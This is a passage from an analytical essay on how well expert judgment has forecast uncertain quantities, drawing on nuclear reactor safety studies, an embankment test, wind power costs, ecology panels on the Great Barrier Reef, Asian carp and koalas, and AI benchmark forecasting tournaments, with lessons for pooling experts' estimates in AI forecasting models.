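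Lohn would ask experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe, how strong it is against one, and how much is unknown, with the three shares adding up to one. He applies this to a study in which one group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and another put it at 25 per cent. Both groups could have the same Belief, the share for evidence of a catastrophe, of 0.05 per cent. The first group might see strong evidence against a catastrophe, while the second sees little evidence either way. Two extra questions would show whether that was the case.

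Combining these answers is harder. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is $1 - 0.85 \times 0.80 = 32$ per cent, and the Plausibility is 100 per cent. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a Belief of 4 per cent, and another gives a Belief of 3 per cent and a Plausibility of 32 per cent. These rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests a version of the geometric pool. He acknowledges that having several rules that give such different results is an important shortcoming.

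The main reply is that decisions need weights. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and would prevent a $100 million loss, so it is worth buying if the probability of the loss is above 10 per cent. A Belief of 3 per cent and a Plausibility of 32 per cent don't settle whether to buy it. If a regulator treats them as limits on the probability, which Lohn warns is not always valid, she will buy the measure if she places the probability more than about a quarter of the way from 3 to 32 per cent. By choosing, she implicitly gives a probability. She could act on Plausibility alone instead, but when ignorance is high, almost every imaginable disaster has a high Plausibility.

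Lohn mainly wants to communicate risk better, and he would keep asking for probabilities alongside the new questions. That seems reasonable for one-off events. His proposal adds less when experts are estimating a data requirement, because an expert who knows little can already give a very wide distribution.

The forecaster can also check whether a decision needs a pooled number. The experts put the chance that the robot needs more than 100,000 hours at between almost zero and 23 per cent. If the laboratory would go ahead at any chance below 30 per cent, their disagreement doesn't affect its decision. If its limit is 15 per cent, it would stop the project based on C's answer but go ahead based on the equal-weight pool's 9 per cent. In that case the forecaster has to choose weights, and should publish them with the reasons.

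## How expert judgment performed in nuclear safety and engineering

Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that experts' estimates of them are almost impossible to check. Engineers who predicted when an embankment would collapse, or how fast wind power would get cheaper, later learned the answers, and the ranges they gave were usually too narrow.

### The Reactor Safety Study against experience

*WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes earlier attempts to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster. For a 1957 report, some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that it could be known. For an unpublished 1965 update, a contractor put the chance of a catastrophe at between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor might run for 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major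 accident. The regulators blamed the error on common-cause failures, in which one mistake disables several parts at once, such as when two pumps fail because a technician maintained both incorrectly.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It used fault trees, which trace an accident back to the component failures that could cause it, and combined the probabilities of those failures. The probabilities came from records where possible and from engineering judgment elsewhere.

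One calculation shows how much the judgment mattered. Some reactors shut down by inserting control rods, and the team wanted the probability that three particular neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails with a probability of about $10^{-4}$. If rods fail independently, the answer is $(10^{-4})^3 = 10^{-12}$. If one failure in a hundred affects all three, it is $10^{-2} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-6}$. The team treated these two values as the lower and upper bounds of a lognormal distribution and took the middle:

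$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}.$$

Lewis and colleagues, who reviewed the study in 1978, wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". They considered the lower bound absurd and saw no reason to put the truth at the logarithmic midpoint of the two bounds. The arithmetic midpoint would have been 500 times higher, at $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

They also compared the study with an actual failure. During a test at a German reactor of American design, the shutdown system had turned out not to work. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years, or about $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ a year. If such a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks, the chance that the system is out of order when the reactor needs it is

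$$1.5 \times 10^{-3} \times \tfrac{2}{52} \approx 6 \times 10^{-5},$$

or four to five times the study's estimate. This is only weak evidence against the study. Even if its estimate was right, there was about a one in five chance of at least one such failure in 659 reactor-years.

Lewis and colleagues accepted subjective probabilities in principle. They noted that the final odds in horse racing agree remarkably well with the results over the long run, because the people who set them are very experienced. Nobody had comparable experience of core melts. Where data were too scarce, the reviewers preferred upper and lower bounds to a single estimate. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the original peer review had been inadequate.

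The industry's defenders thought the study had overestimated the risk, but they didn't defend its precision. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* drew on critiques by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which utilities fund. It concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article comparing the predictions with reactor experience, cites a milder EPRI verdict that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly". Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, hadn't been able to tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low.

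Core melts provide very little data. Part of a core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, after roughly 500 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. At the study's rate, the chance of a melt by then was only about 2.5 per cent. American reactors have since run for roughly another 4,500 reactor-years without a second melt. Over the whole period, the study's rate implies a 22 per cent chance of at least one melt, so the record is consistent with that rate. One melt in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any rate from about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ per reactor-year, a range of more than 200-fold. Foreign accidents add less evidence than the number of melted cores suggests, because a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima in 2011.

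Robert Budnitz, a former critic of the study who had served on the Lewis committee, later judged it more kindly. Bartel quotes him as saying that, 40 years on, it had missed no important accident sequences and its frequencies were "more or less right". His opinion is informed, but most of the frequencies he could compare with the study's came from later models of the same kind. The study's ranking of accidents is easier to defend. It drew attention to small coolant leaks like the one at Three Mile Island and found that large pipe breaks mattered less than engineers had thought.

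### Formal panels for accident models

The NRC's next major risk study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants. Critics of the first draft had objected to its informal use of judgment, so the organisers set up formal expert panels for the second. They trained the experts in stating probabilities, presented the technical issues, gave them time for their own analyses and discussion, and then interviewed each one separately. Analysts combined the answers with equal weights. The NRC expected the results to play a significant part in its policy on severe accidents, and asked for another peer review.

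The panels considered questions such as how much pressure a containment building could withstand. Some experts were almost sure that molten fuel would burn through the steel shell of one type of containment, while others were almost sure that it wouldn't. The average of their probabilities matched nobody's view, but the records showed the split and the reasons for it. These records were a clear improvement on the 1975 study, whose calculations Lewis and colleagues had found almost impossible to follow. The panels' accuracy is still unknown, because few plants have had an accident that would test it.

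In the 1990s the European Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran expert panels on what happens after a reactor releases radioactive material. The organisers asked about measurable quantities, such as the concentration of a substance at a given distance downwind, and inferred the parameters of their accident models from the experts' answers. They also asked calibration questions. For questions about how a plume spreads, the correct answers could come from experiments in which scientists release a harmless tracer and measure where it goes.

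This is the only nuclear study described here that tested its experts against known answers, and Cooke and colleagues count it among the main applications of the Classical Model. But the tests covered only part of the problem. Predicting a tracer's path well shows some skill at judging plumes, but it is much weaker evidence that an expert can estimate how many cancers a large release would cause decades later.

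### Two estimates of the same earthquake risk

In the late 1980s, two groups estimated earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the NRC, and EPRI worked for the utilities. Both used panels of qualified experts, but at many sites Livermore's mean estimates were much higher than EPRI's, though the medians were closer.

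Much of the gap came from how the experts' answers were combined, especially from the influence of one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, whose model predicted unusually strong shaking. A single high estimate can dominate the mean. If four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at $10^{-5}$ and a fifth puts it at $10^{-3}$, the mean is about $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$, or 21 times the median, and almost all of it comes from the fifth expert. That expert may be right, but the regulator should know that the result depends on one person's estimate.

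Livermore later repeated part of the elicitation with a revised procedure, and its mean hazard estimates moved closer to EPRI's. Neither group had learned the true hazard in the meantime, because the relevant earthquakes are so rare that it might take tens of thousands of years of records to measure the hazard at a site. The convergence is therefore evidence that the procedure had caused much of the disagreement. The dispute led to the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) process, which makes an agreed range easier to defend but doesn't show that the range contains the true value.

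### Pipe breaks and the effect of pooling

The NRC also wanted to revise the rules on how large a pipe break a plant must be able to survive, so it needed to know how often breaks of each size would cause a loss of coolant. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008), known as NUREG-1829, reports the results of a 12-member panel. The panel considered six break sizes and three plant ages, up to 60 years. Because large breaks had never happened, the experts mostly compared each case with a reference case whose frequency the panel had estimated from operating records and fracture models. For example, an expert might say that a certain weld was ten times as likely to break as the one in the reference case, and give a low and a high value for that ratio.

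The analysts assumed that some experts were overconfident. They measured the width of each expert's distribution by the ratio of the 95 per cent quantile to the median, and widened any distribution narrower than the panel's average to match it. Suppose five experts have ratios of 5, 8, 10, 20 and 30. The geometric mean is about 12, so the first three rise to 12 and the other two stay the same. This corrects experts who are more confident than their colleagues, but if the whole panel is overconfident, 12 is also too low. Analysts could detect that only by asking the experts questions with known answers.

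The pooling rule had a larger effect than the overconfidence correction. Tregoning and colleagues mainly pooled the experts' estimates with the geometric mean, which is the log-scale quantile average from the previous section. The results were close to the panel's medians, whereas other rules gave much higher means and upper limits. For example, if 11 experts put a frequency at $10^{-7}$ a year and one puts it at $10^{-5}$, the geometric mean is about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ and the arithmetic mean is about six times as high, at $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$. Tregoning and colleagues didn't recommend a single set of frequencies for every purpose. Analysts who later used the report to model individual plants also got different frequencies depending on how they converted its figures.

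Small leaks do occur, so the panel's estimates for them can be checked against operating records. For the largest pipes, 5,000 reactor-years without a break would rule out only rates above about 6 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the panel's estimates were far below that. A regulator can trace each figure to a person, a reference case and a pooling rule, but cannot tell whether the geometric or the arithmetic mean is closer to the true rate.

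### Predicting when an embankment would fail

*Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions* (Hynes and Vanmarcke, 1976) describes a test in which seven internationally known specialists predicted the height of fill that could be added to a test embankment on soft clay before it collapsed. Each gave a best estimate and a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height. The builders then added fill until the embankment failed, and none of the seven ranges contained the true height.

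If the engineers' 50 per cent ranges had been right and their errors independent, the probability of all seven missing would have been $0.5^7$, or one in 128. But they were all predicting the same collapse from similar soil data, so their errors may have been related, which makes the misses weaker evidence that the ranges were too narrow. The result is still striking because the engineers were working within their own speciality and had to reach only 50 per cent coverage. One possible reason is that engineers design embankments to stay up, so even a very experienced engineer may rarely find out how much more load an embankment could have taken, and gets much less feedback than a racecourse bookmaker.

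### The falling cost of wind power

The best engineering example for a forecaster is a pair of surveys on wind power, because the experts were predicting a continuous quantity that changed quickly. In 2015 wind specialists estimated the future levelised cost of electricity, which spreads the cost of building, financing and running a wind farm over the power it produces. In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) compared those estimates with the first five years of results and surveyed the industry again.

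| Quantity | 2014 | Typical forecast for 2030 | Actual result in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of onshore wind | Baseline | Median forecasts across all types of wind power were 24–30% lower | 28–36% lower |
| Cost of offshore wind | Baseline | As above | 28–49% lower |
| Onshore turbine, North America | 1.9 MW | 3.25 MW | 2.5 MW (US) |
| Onshore turbine, Europe | 2.5 MW | 3.75 MW | 3.1 MW |
| Offshore turbine, Europe | 3.4 MW | 11 MW | 7.0 MW |

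Costs had therefore fallen about as much in five years as the experts expected in 16. The survey also asked for a low-cost scenario, with a 10 per cent chance that costs would be even lower, and a high-cost scenario, with a 10 per cent chance that they would be even higher, which together form an 80 per cent interval. For both onshore and offshore wind, actual costs fell below the typical expert's interval. The two misses are not independent, since both industries benefited from cheap finance and larger turbines, and five years is a short test of forecasts that ran to 2050. But the experts clearly overestimated costs, whereas a sceptic might expect people who work in the industry to underestimate them.

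Some of the fall came from interest rates and steel prices, which the experts had been told to ignore. Wiser and colleagues estimated that adjusting for them would narrow the onshore gap by only about 5 per cent of the cost. Auctions also put more pressure on prices than the experts may have expected. Turbines grew faster too, reaching 44 to 48 per cent of the growth expected by 2030 in less than a third of the time.

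Extending the historical trend would have done no better than the experts for onshore wind. Its cost had typically fallen by 10 to 20 per cent each time global installed capacity doubled, and the experts' median forecasts were consistent with that. Between 2014 and 2019 it fell by 35 to 46 per cent per doubling. For offshore wind, the experts did better than the trend. Costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so extrapolation would probably have predicted further rises. The experts correctly expected costs to fall, but underestimated how fast.

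The more accurate forecasters gave lower central and low-cost estimates, with a wider gap between them. For offshore wind, they were more often among the specialists the organisers had identified in advance as leading experts. For onshore wind, they tended to know about whole systems rather than components, and about several regions. The type of organisation they worked for made no significant difference. These results are more favourable to eminent experts than those from the workshops of Burgman and colleagues, but they depend on one surprise that affected everybody, so anyone who was optimistic in 2015 would have looked skilful in 2019.

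The second survey, in 2020, drew 140 experts. The first had supplied a default figure for the current cost, which might have anchored the answers, so this time the experts had to give their own. They expected costs in 2050 to be about half what the 2015 panel had expected, mainly because they started from a lower current cost. The percentage falls they predicted were similar to those in 2015. For onshore wind, their predictions implied that costs would fall by about 13 per cent with each doubling of capacity.

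The experts had therefore updated the level but expected the rate to return to its historical value. That may have been sensible, because a burst of progress can end. If the burst continued, however, the error would grow quickly. After two more doublings, the cost would fall to 76 per cent of its original value at a 13 per cent rate, but to 36 per cent at a 40 per cent rate.

### Experts compared with trend models

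Wind might have been an unusual case. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts with simple statistical models for six energy technologies. They took forecasts from several past years and checked them against costs in 2019. The models used one of two rules. Wright's law relates cost $C$ to cumulative production $X$:

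$$C = aX^{-b},$$

so that each doubling of production lowers the cost by the fraction $1 - 2^{-b}$. If $b$ is 0.32, the cost falls by 20 per cent per doubling. Moore's law, in its general form, has the cost fall by a constant percentage each year. A model can turn the past irregularity of a trend into a range for the future.

The models' 5 to 95 per cent ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC, a research centre involved in the work, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. But both the experts and the models overestimated the 2019 cost for five of the six technologies.

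This only appears to contradict Wiser and colleagues, who saw no reason to think that expert elicitation was less accurate than other methods for wind. Their evidence was mostly about central forecasts for one technology, whereas Meng and colleagues also compared the ranges. The models' ranges were generally wider, and when all the forecasts underestimate progress, a wider range is more likely to include the true value. Part of the models' advantage was therefore better calibration, which experts could in principle match by giving wider ranges.

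The comparison has limits that its authors acknowledge. It covers only a few technologies, all in the energy sector, over at most ten years. The same policies and market changes affected several of them, so they don't provide six independent tests. Some of the experts' ranges did contain the true cost. Models also need a history of costs and production, which new technologies don't have.

The case for trend models also draws on evidence from outside energy. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six rules by forecasting the costs of 62 technologies as if from past dates. Wright's law gave the best forecasts. They didn't include experts, so the study doesn't show whether Wright's law forecasts better than an expert panel.

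Experts can also contribute without predicting costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. Analysts then use the past record of similar technologies to estimate how fast its cost will fall. In tests on solar panels, concentrated solar power and onshore wind, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. Those figures should be read alongside the width of the ranges, because a wide enough range will overlap with almost anything. Still, the method has the advantage that experts judge features they can examine today.

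### Which cases resemble AI?

The probability of an AI catastrophe resembles the probability of a core melt because both concern rare or unprecedented events in complicated systems, where one failure might disable several safeguards. The nuclear methods can document who believed what about such a probability and why, but the nuclear record gives no reason to expect an accurate answer. Most inputs to AI forecasting models, such as a data requirement or a research speed-up, are instead ordinary quantities that someone may later observe.

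Estimating how many hours of recordings the boiler robot will have used when it first passes a test is somewhat like estimating how much fill would make the embankment collapse, as the engineers did. Roboticists may know of many robots that worked with a given amount of data without knowing how little would have been enough, so there is some reason to doubt their 50 per cent ranges.

Fast-falling technology costs are the closest match for most AI parameters. Algorithmic efficiency and the amount of data needed for a given skill can change with investment, competition and industry size, as wind costs did. The people who know most about these parameters also work in the field and have reasons to be optimistic, but in energy, experts in that position usually underestimated cost declines.

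These comparisons don't establish that experts always underestimate progress, because they cover only well-documented technologies, which may have done better than those that companies abandoned. Wind power also has a stable unit of output and decades of data, whereas the data requirement for household repairs has no standard unit or long history, and a new type of robot could make the old trend irrelevant. For the research speed-up, a trend line would rest on even fewer observations. Experts may be most useful there, as they were for offshore wind, where they recognised that the old trend was about to reverse.

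The wind surveys suggest separating today's level from the rate of change. Suppose an expert says that the robot would need 20,000 hours with current methods. In four years, the requirement would be about 10,400 hours if it falls by 15 per cent a year, but about 2,600 if it falls by 40 per cent a year. If the faster rate is correct, an expert who corrects the starting figure after every new result but always assumes the slower rate will keep overestimating the hours needed. The forecaster can ask for the rate separately and compare the panel's range with the past variation in similar trends. If the panel's range is narrower, its members should explain why they expect the future to be more predictable than the past.

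## How expert judgment performed in ecology

Ecologists often need numbers before anyone can measure them, such as how many starfish will infest a coral reef next year. Agencies already monitor the reef, so some of these numbers are known within months. Researchers can then score the forecasts a panel made before and after its members talked to each other.

### Fourteen forecasts for the Great Barrier Reef

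*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports the most complete test of this kind. In March 2016 Victoria Hemming and colleagues asked 14 questions about results that monitoring agencies had not yet collected. Seven were about physical conditions, such as the flow of the Burdekin River, and the rest were about living things, such as the commercial catch of coral trout. The team invited 305 people, of whom 76 answered the first round and 58 stayed for the second. Participants were randomly assigned to eight groups, which had five to nine members each after dropouts. The exercise lasted five weeks and took place by email after an opening conference call.

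The true values became available between May and October. The team couldn't score a question about stranded turtles because the agency had changed how it collected the data, leaving 13 questions.

To compare errors across questions, the team rescaled each one so that the lowest best estimate from any participant was 0 and the highest was 1. If the rescaled truth is $x$ and an estimate is $b$, the error is

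$$\left|\log_{10}\frac{x+1}{b+1}\right|,$$

averaged over the questions. When the truth is near the bottom of the range, an error of 0.042 means missing by about 10 per cent of the range, and an error of 0.027 means missing by about 6 per cent.

| Median result | First answers | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Error of an individual | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Error of a group's average | 0.032 | 0.027 |
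| Groups' 80% intervals containing the truth | 69% | 77% |
| Width of groups' intervals, as a share of the range | 20% | 20% |

Averaging the first answers reduced the typical error from 0.042 to 0.032, and discussion reduced it further to 0.027. Averaging accounts for about two thirds of the total reduction if it is counted first, and about half if discussion is counted first. It therefore helped at least as much as discussion, and it takes an analyst a few minutes.

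Averaging still reduced the error much less than it would have if the experts' errors had been independent. It cut the error by a quarter, and if the experts were equally accurate, averaging just two with independent errors would have cut it by more. For groups of about seven, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between any two experts' errors. With the same correlation, the average of all 58 people would have an error of 0.030, which is what the team found. This is a rough calculation from medians, but it suggests that the 0.3 assumed earlier for the boiler panel may be too low. At 0.5, averaging ten experts reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones would.

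Discussion seems mainly to have corrected mistakes. On the starfish question, one participant changed an estimate of 60 per survey tow to 0.6, and another had misremembered where the reef was. The facilitator also clarified two ambiguous questions between rounds. When individuals changed a best estimate, the new one was closer to the truth about two thirds of the time. For the groups' averages, the figure was only 52 per cent. The groups still improved overall, perhaps because a few of the corrections were very large. No control group answered twice without feedback, so part of the gain may have come from seeing the questions a second time.

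The improvement in the intervals is less certain. It amounts to one more question out of 13, and a panel with perfect 80 per cent intervals would capture nine or fewer true values about a quarter of the time. All eight groups also answered the same questions, so they don't provide eight separate tests. However, the groups didn't get better coverage by giving wider intervals.

Nobody can say how much the four-step interval format helped, because every participant used it. In the first round, their 80 per cent intervals contained the truth 69 per cent of the time, which almost matches the 68 per cent in the earlier experiments on interval questions, so participants were still somewhat overconfident with this format. The overconfidence was concentrated among the men, whose intervals contained the truth 61 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the women. That difference could be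 partly luck, because the team compared participants on many characteristics.

### Weighting the reef experts

In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues reused the second-round answers to test whether performance weights would have helped. They converted the answers to 5, 50 and 95 per cent quantiles and applied the Classical Model to each of the eight groups. Only 23 of the 58 people had calibration scores above 0.05. The table gives the median result across the groups.

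| Rule | Calibration score | Calibration × information | 90% intervals containing the truth | Width, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile average | 0.10 | 0.14 | 77% | 25% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.36 | 0.41 | 85% | 42% |
| Linear pool, performance weights with the best cutoff | 0.36 | 0.50–0.60 | 85% | About a third |

Performance weights narrowed the intervals by about 10 per cent of the range and left their calibration unchanged. Cooke and colleagues found the same kind of benefit in panels from other fields. But Hemming and colleagues tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, so the true gain is probably smaller than this already modest figure. With the best cutoff, some groups' central estimates were also less accurate than the median individual's.

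Switching from quantile averaging to an equal-weight linear pool made a larger difference to calibration, and it requires no calibration questions. Part of the quantile average's poor result came from how the analysts handled zeros. The software needs each expert's quantiles to differ, so they had replaced lower limits of zero with 0.00001, and true values of zero then counted as misses. After they corrected this, the linear pool's 90 per cent intervals contained the true value 90 per cent of the time, and the quantile average's did so 76 per cent of the time. A forecaster who asks how many of 100 boilers a robot will fail to repair could have the same problem, because the answer may be zero.

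The team also found it hard to write questions whose answers would be known within three to six months, even for such a heavily monitored reef.

### Asian carp in Lake Erie

Bighead and silver carp escaped from American ponds and lakes into rivers, and fishery managers feared they would invade the Great Lakes. Separating the Great Lakes from the Mississippi basin would cost an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* (Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues, 2014) used the Classical Model to estimate how the carp would affect Lake Erie and which barriers would stop them.

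Eleven experts each gave an interview, typically four hours long. The 15 calibration questions covered the weight of four fish species in the lake in 2011, what several species ate, and the kilograms of carp that crews caught in part of the Chicago waterway system in 2012. Nine of the 11 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, a much higher share than in the reef study. They gave fixed quantiles rather than four-step answers, but the comparison doesn't show that fixed quantiles are the better format, because these were mostly fisheries specialists interviewed at length. The analysts also used a slightly more lenient version of the test because one expert had skipped four questions.

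| Combination | Calibration score | Information score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Performance weights, best cutoff | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Performance weights, five experts | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The best cutoff gave one expert all the weight. The study's supplement, *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, reports that this expert kept all the weight no matter which single calibration question the analysts removed.

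For the out-of-sample test, Cooke and colleagues dropped the expert who had skipped questions. They calculated performance weights from every possible set of one to six questions, nearly 10,000 sets, and compared the results with equal weights. Performance weights did better on average for every set size, but usually by less than in the table.

Weights based on only one or two questions still beat equal weights, although one question can hardly identify the best expert. The individual scores may explain why. Seven of the 11 experts had a higher product of calibration and information than the equal-weight pool, so one picked at random would probably have beaten it too. The pool was well calibrated but less informative than any of its members. The test is therefore good evidence that equal weights made the intervals very wide, but weaker evidence that the method can find the best expert.

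The choice of weights changed some of the advice. Chemical attractants and repellents looked like a promising way to keep carp out only with performance weights, while physical nets looked promising only with equal weights. Nobody could check which result was right, because most of the target questions assumed that carp were already established in the lake, and in 2014 there was no evidence that they were.

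### Counting koalas

An expert panel's estimates for Australia's koalas guided a decision before they were compared with field data. Adams-Hosking, McBride and colleagues (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to elicit population trends for the koala*, asked 15 specialists for four-step estimates of koala numbers and trends in each region. The combined estimate for Australia was 329,000 koalas, with a range of 144,000 to 605,000. The experts estimated an average decline of 24 per cent over six generations, three past and three future.

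The koalas of Queensland, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) had been listed as Vulnerable since 2012. In 2021 a scientific committee found them eligible for the Endangered category, according to the Department of Agriculture, Water and the Environment's *Conservation Advice for Phascolarctos populations of QLD NSW and the ACT*. A critical opinion column in The Spectator Australia says the decision drew on the panel's numbers, which analysts projected back to 2001 and forward to 2021 before subtracting losses from the 2019–20 bushfires. The committee's figures were 185,000 koalas in 2001 and 92,000 in 2021, a fall of 50.3 per cent, which met the 50 per cent threshold.

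*NSW koala baseline survey summary report 2025* (Gallahar, Hope and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, large-scale field survey of New South Wales that recorded male koalas' bellows at night and searched for koalas with heat-sensing drones. With data from related programmes, it covered more than 3,500 sites. A statistical model then gave an estimate of 274,000 koalas in the state, with a 95 per cent interval of 231,000 to 320,000. According to a data record by McAlpine and Adams-Hosking, the panel's mean for New South Wales and the ACT had been about 36,000, less than a seventh of the later estimate.

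Population growth is unlikely to explain the higher figure. According to the column, the panel's estimates date from 2012, so koala numbers would have had to grow by about 18 per cent a year for 12 years, through the bushfires. The panel expected them to fall. The NSW Government's *NSW koala baseline survey to drive conservation action* attributes the higher figure to better technology and wider surveys.

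The new figure may also be wrong. Pugh (2026) disputes it in *Problems With NSW's Koala Baseline Model*, a critique from a forest campaign group, and notes that it is more than ten times most other estimates. National estimates by CSIRO, Australia's science agency, have also changed substantially.

| National estimate | Koalas |
|---|---|
| Expert panel | 144,000–605,000 |
| CSIRO, 2023 | 287,830–628,010 |
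| CSIRO, 2024 | 224,000–524,000 |
| CSIRO, 2025 | 729,000–918,000 |

CSIRO's *2024 update of National Koala Population estimates* (2024) explains that its estimates rest on data instead of expert opinion, but that the data are limited, fragmented and biased. In 2024 the expert panel appeared to have done well, but its whole range lay below the range published in 2025. If the 2025 figures are roughly right, most of the experts probably undercounted for the same reason, perhaps because koalas are hard to see.

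If the panel missed the same share of koalas in every year, its estimate of the percentage decline would still be correct, even though its population estimates were too low. That decline decided the koalas' legal listing, but the estimate remains unchecked because the New South Wales survey is a baseline and doesn't measure how numbers changed before it began.

### How far the results carry over to AI

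The reef panel relied on recent measurements, which it had for many of the quantities it forecast. Hemming's team suspected that participants had anchored on past data, and some participants' comments suggested that they had extended it in a straight line. This works when next year resembles last year, but the team questioned how well experts would do if conditions differed greatly from those in the data. The study didn't compare the panel's forecasts with simply repeating the previous measurement, so it is unclear how much the experts' knowledge added.

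For some AI quantities, a panel could reasonably expect gains like those on the reef. A panel forecasting the best score on an established benchmark six months from now, for example, has past data and will soon learn the answer. A panel estimating the boiler robot's data requirement has no such data and won't soon learn the answer. Its task is more like the carp questions, which were about what would happen under conditions that nobody had observed.

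The size of the reef gains also doesn't carry over to estimates of how many hours of robot data are needed. The error formula adds one to each rescaled value, so large proportional errors near the bottom of a wide range barely change the score. The true starfish density was 0.14, and at least one first answer was 60. With a range that wide, an estimate of 1.4, ten times the true value, counts as an error of less than 0.01. A tenfold error in a data requirement could decide whether a project is affordable. Researchers would have to score the reef answers on a plain logarithmic scale to learn whether averaging and discussion reduce such proportional errors.

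Like the koala count, today's research speed-up already has a value, but people see only parts of it, and different ways of measuring it give very different answers. Panel members who have all read the same staff surveys could agree closely and be wrong by a large factor. The first measurement might match their answers too, if it misses the same things they did. The organisers should therefore say in advance which measurement will settle the question, and keep the experts' answers so they can be rescored when a better measurement appears.

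## How expert judgment about AI has performed

Some numerical forecasts of AI progress are now old enough for researchers to score. Most of the scored forecasts are about benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems), because these forecasts can be clearly checked within a year or two. Only a few are about the parameters that forecasting models need.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded 169 specialists and superforecasters for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Its 172 questions covered subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group gave to four things AI later achieved.

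| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 25 or 43 per cent chance often happen, so apart from the Olympiad, the specialists' record is only mildly bad. The superforecasters' record is worse. But general advances in AI contributed to all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

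Specialists also expected more progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and they were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among specialists and $4.50 among superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The specialists' median forecast was 60 times that amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. But wind costs had fallen faster than experts predicted, so a forecaster can't correct a panel's estimates by assuming that experts always underestimate technological progress.

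Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat the two simple rules of predicting no change and extending the current trend. Even the median forecast didn't beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits such rules. So the comparison doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the AI results.

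Accuracy on these questions also did not correlate with people's beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so short-term scores were almost no help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust.

### Benchmark forecasts since 2025

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In November and December 2025 it asked them to predict the best score any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

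The test had only 15 problems, so luck may account for some of what looks like five years of progress in a few weeks. According to a note below the post, the four leading models had each solved one problem before the survey, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 then solved five, including two that none of those models had solved. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would get five or more right about one time in six. The panel still underestimated the result, because the question asked for the best score by any model, and participants could have allowed for lucky runs raising that score.

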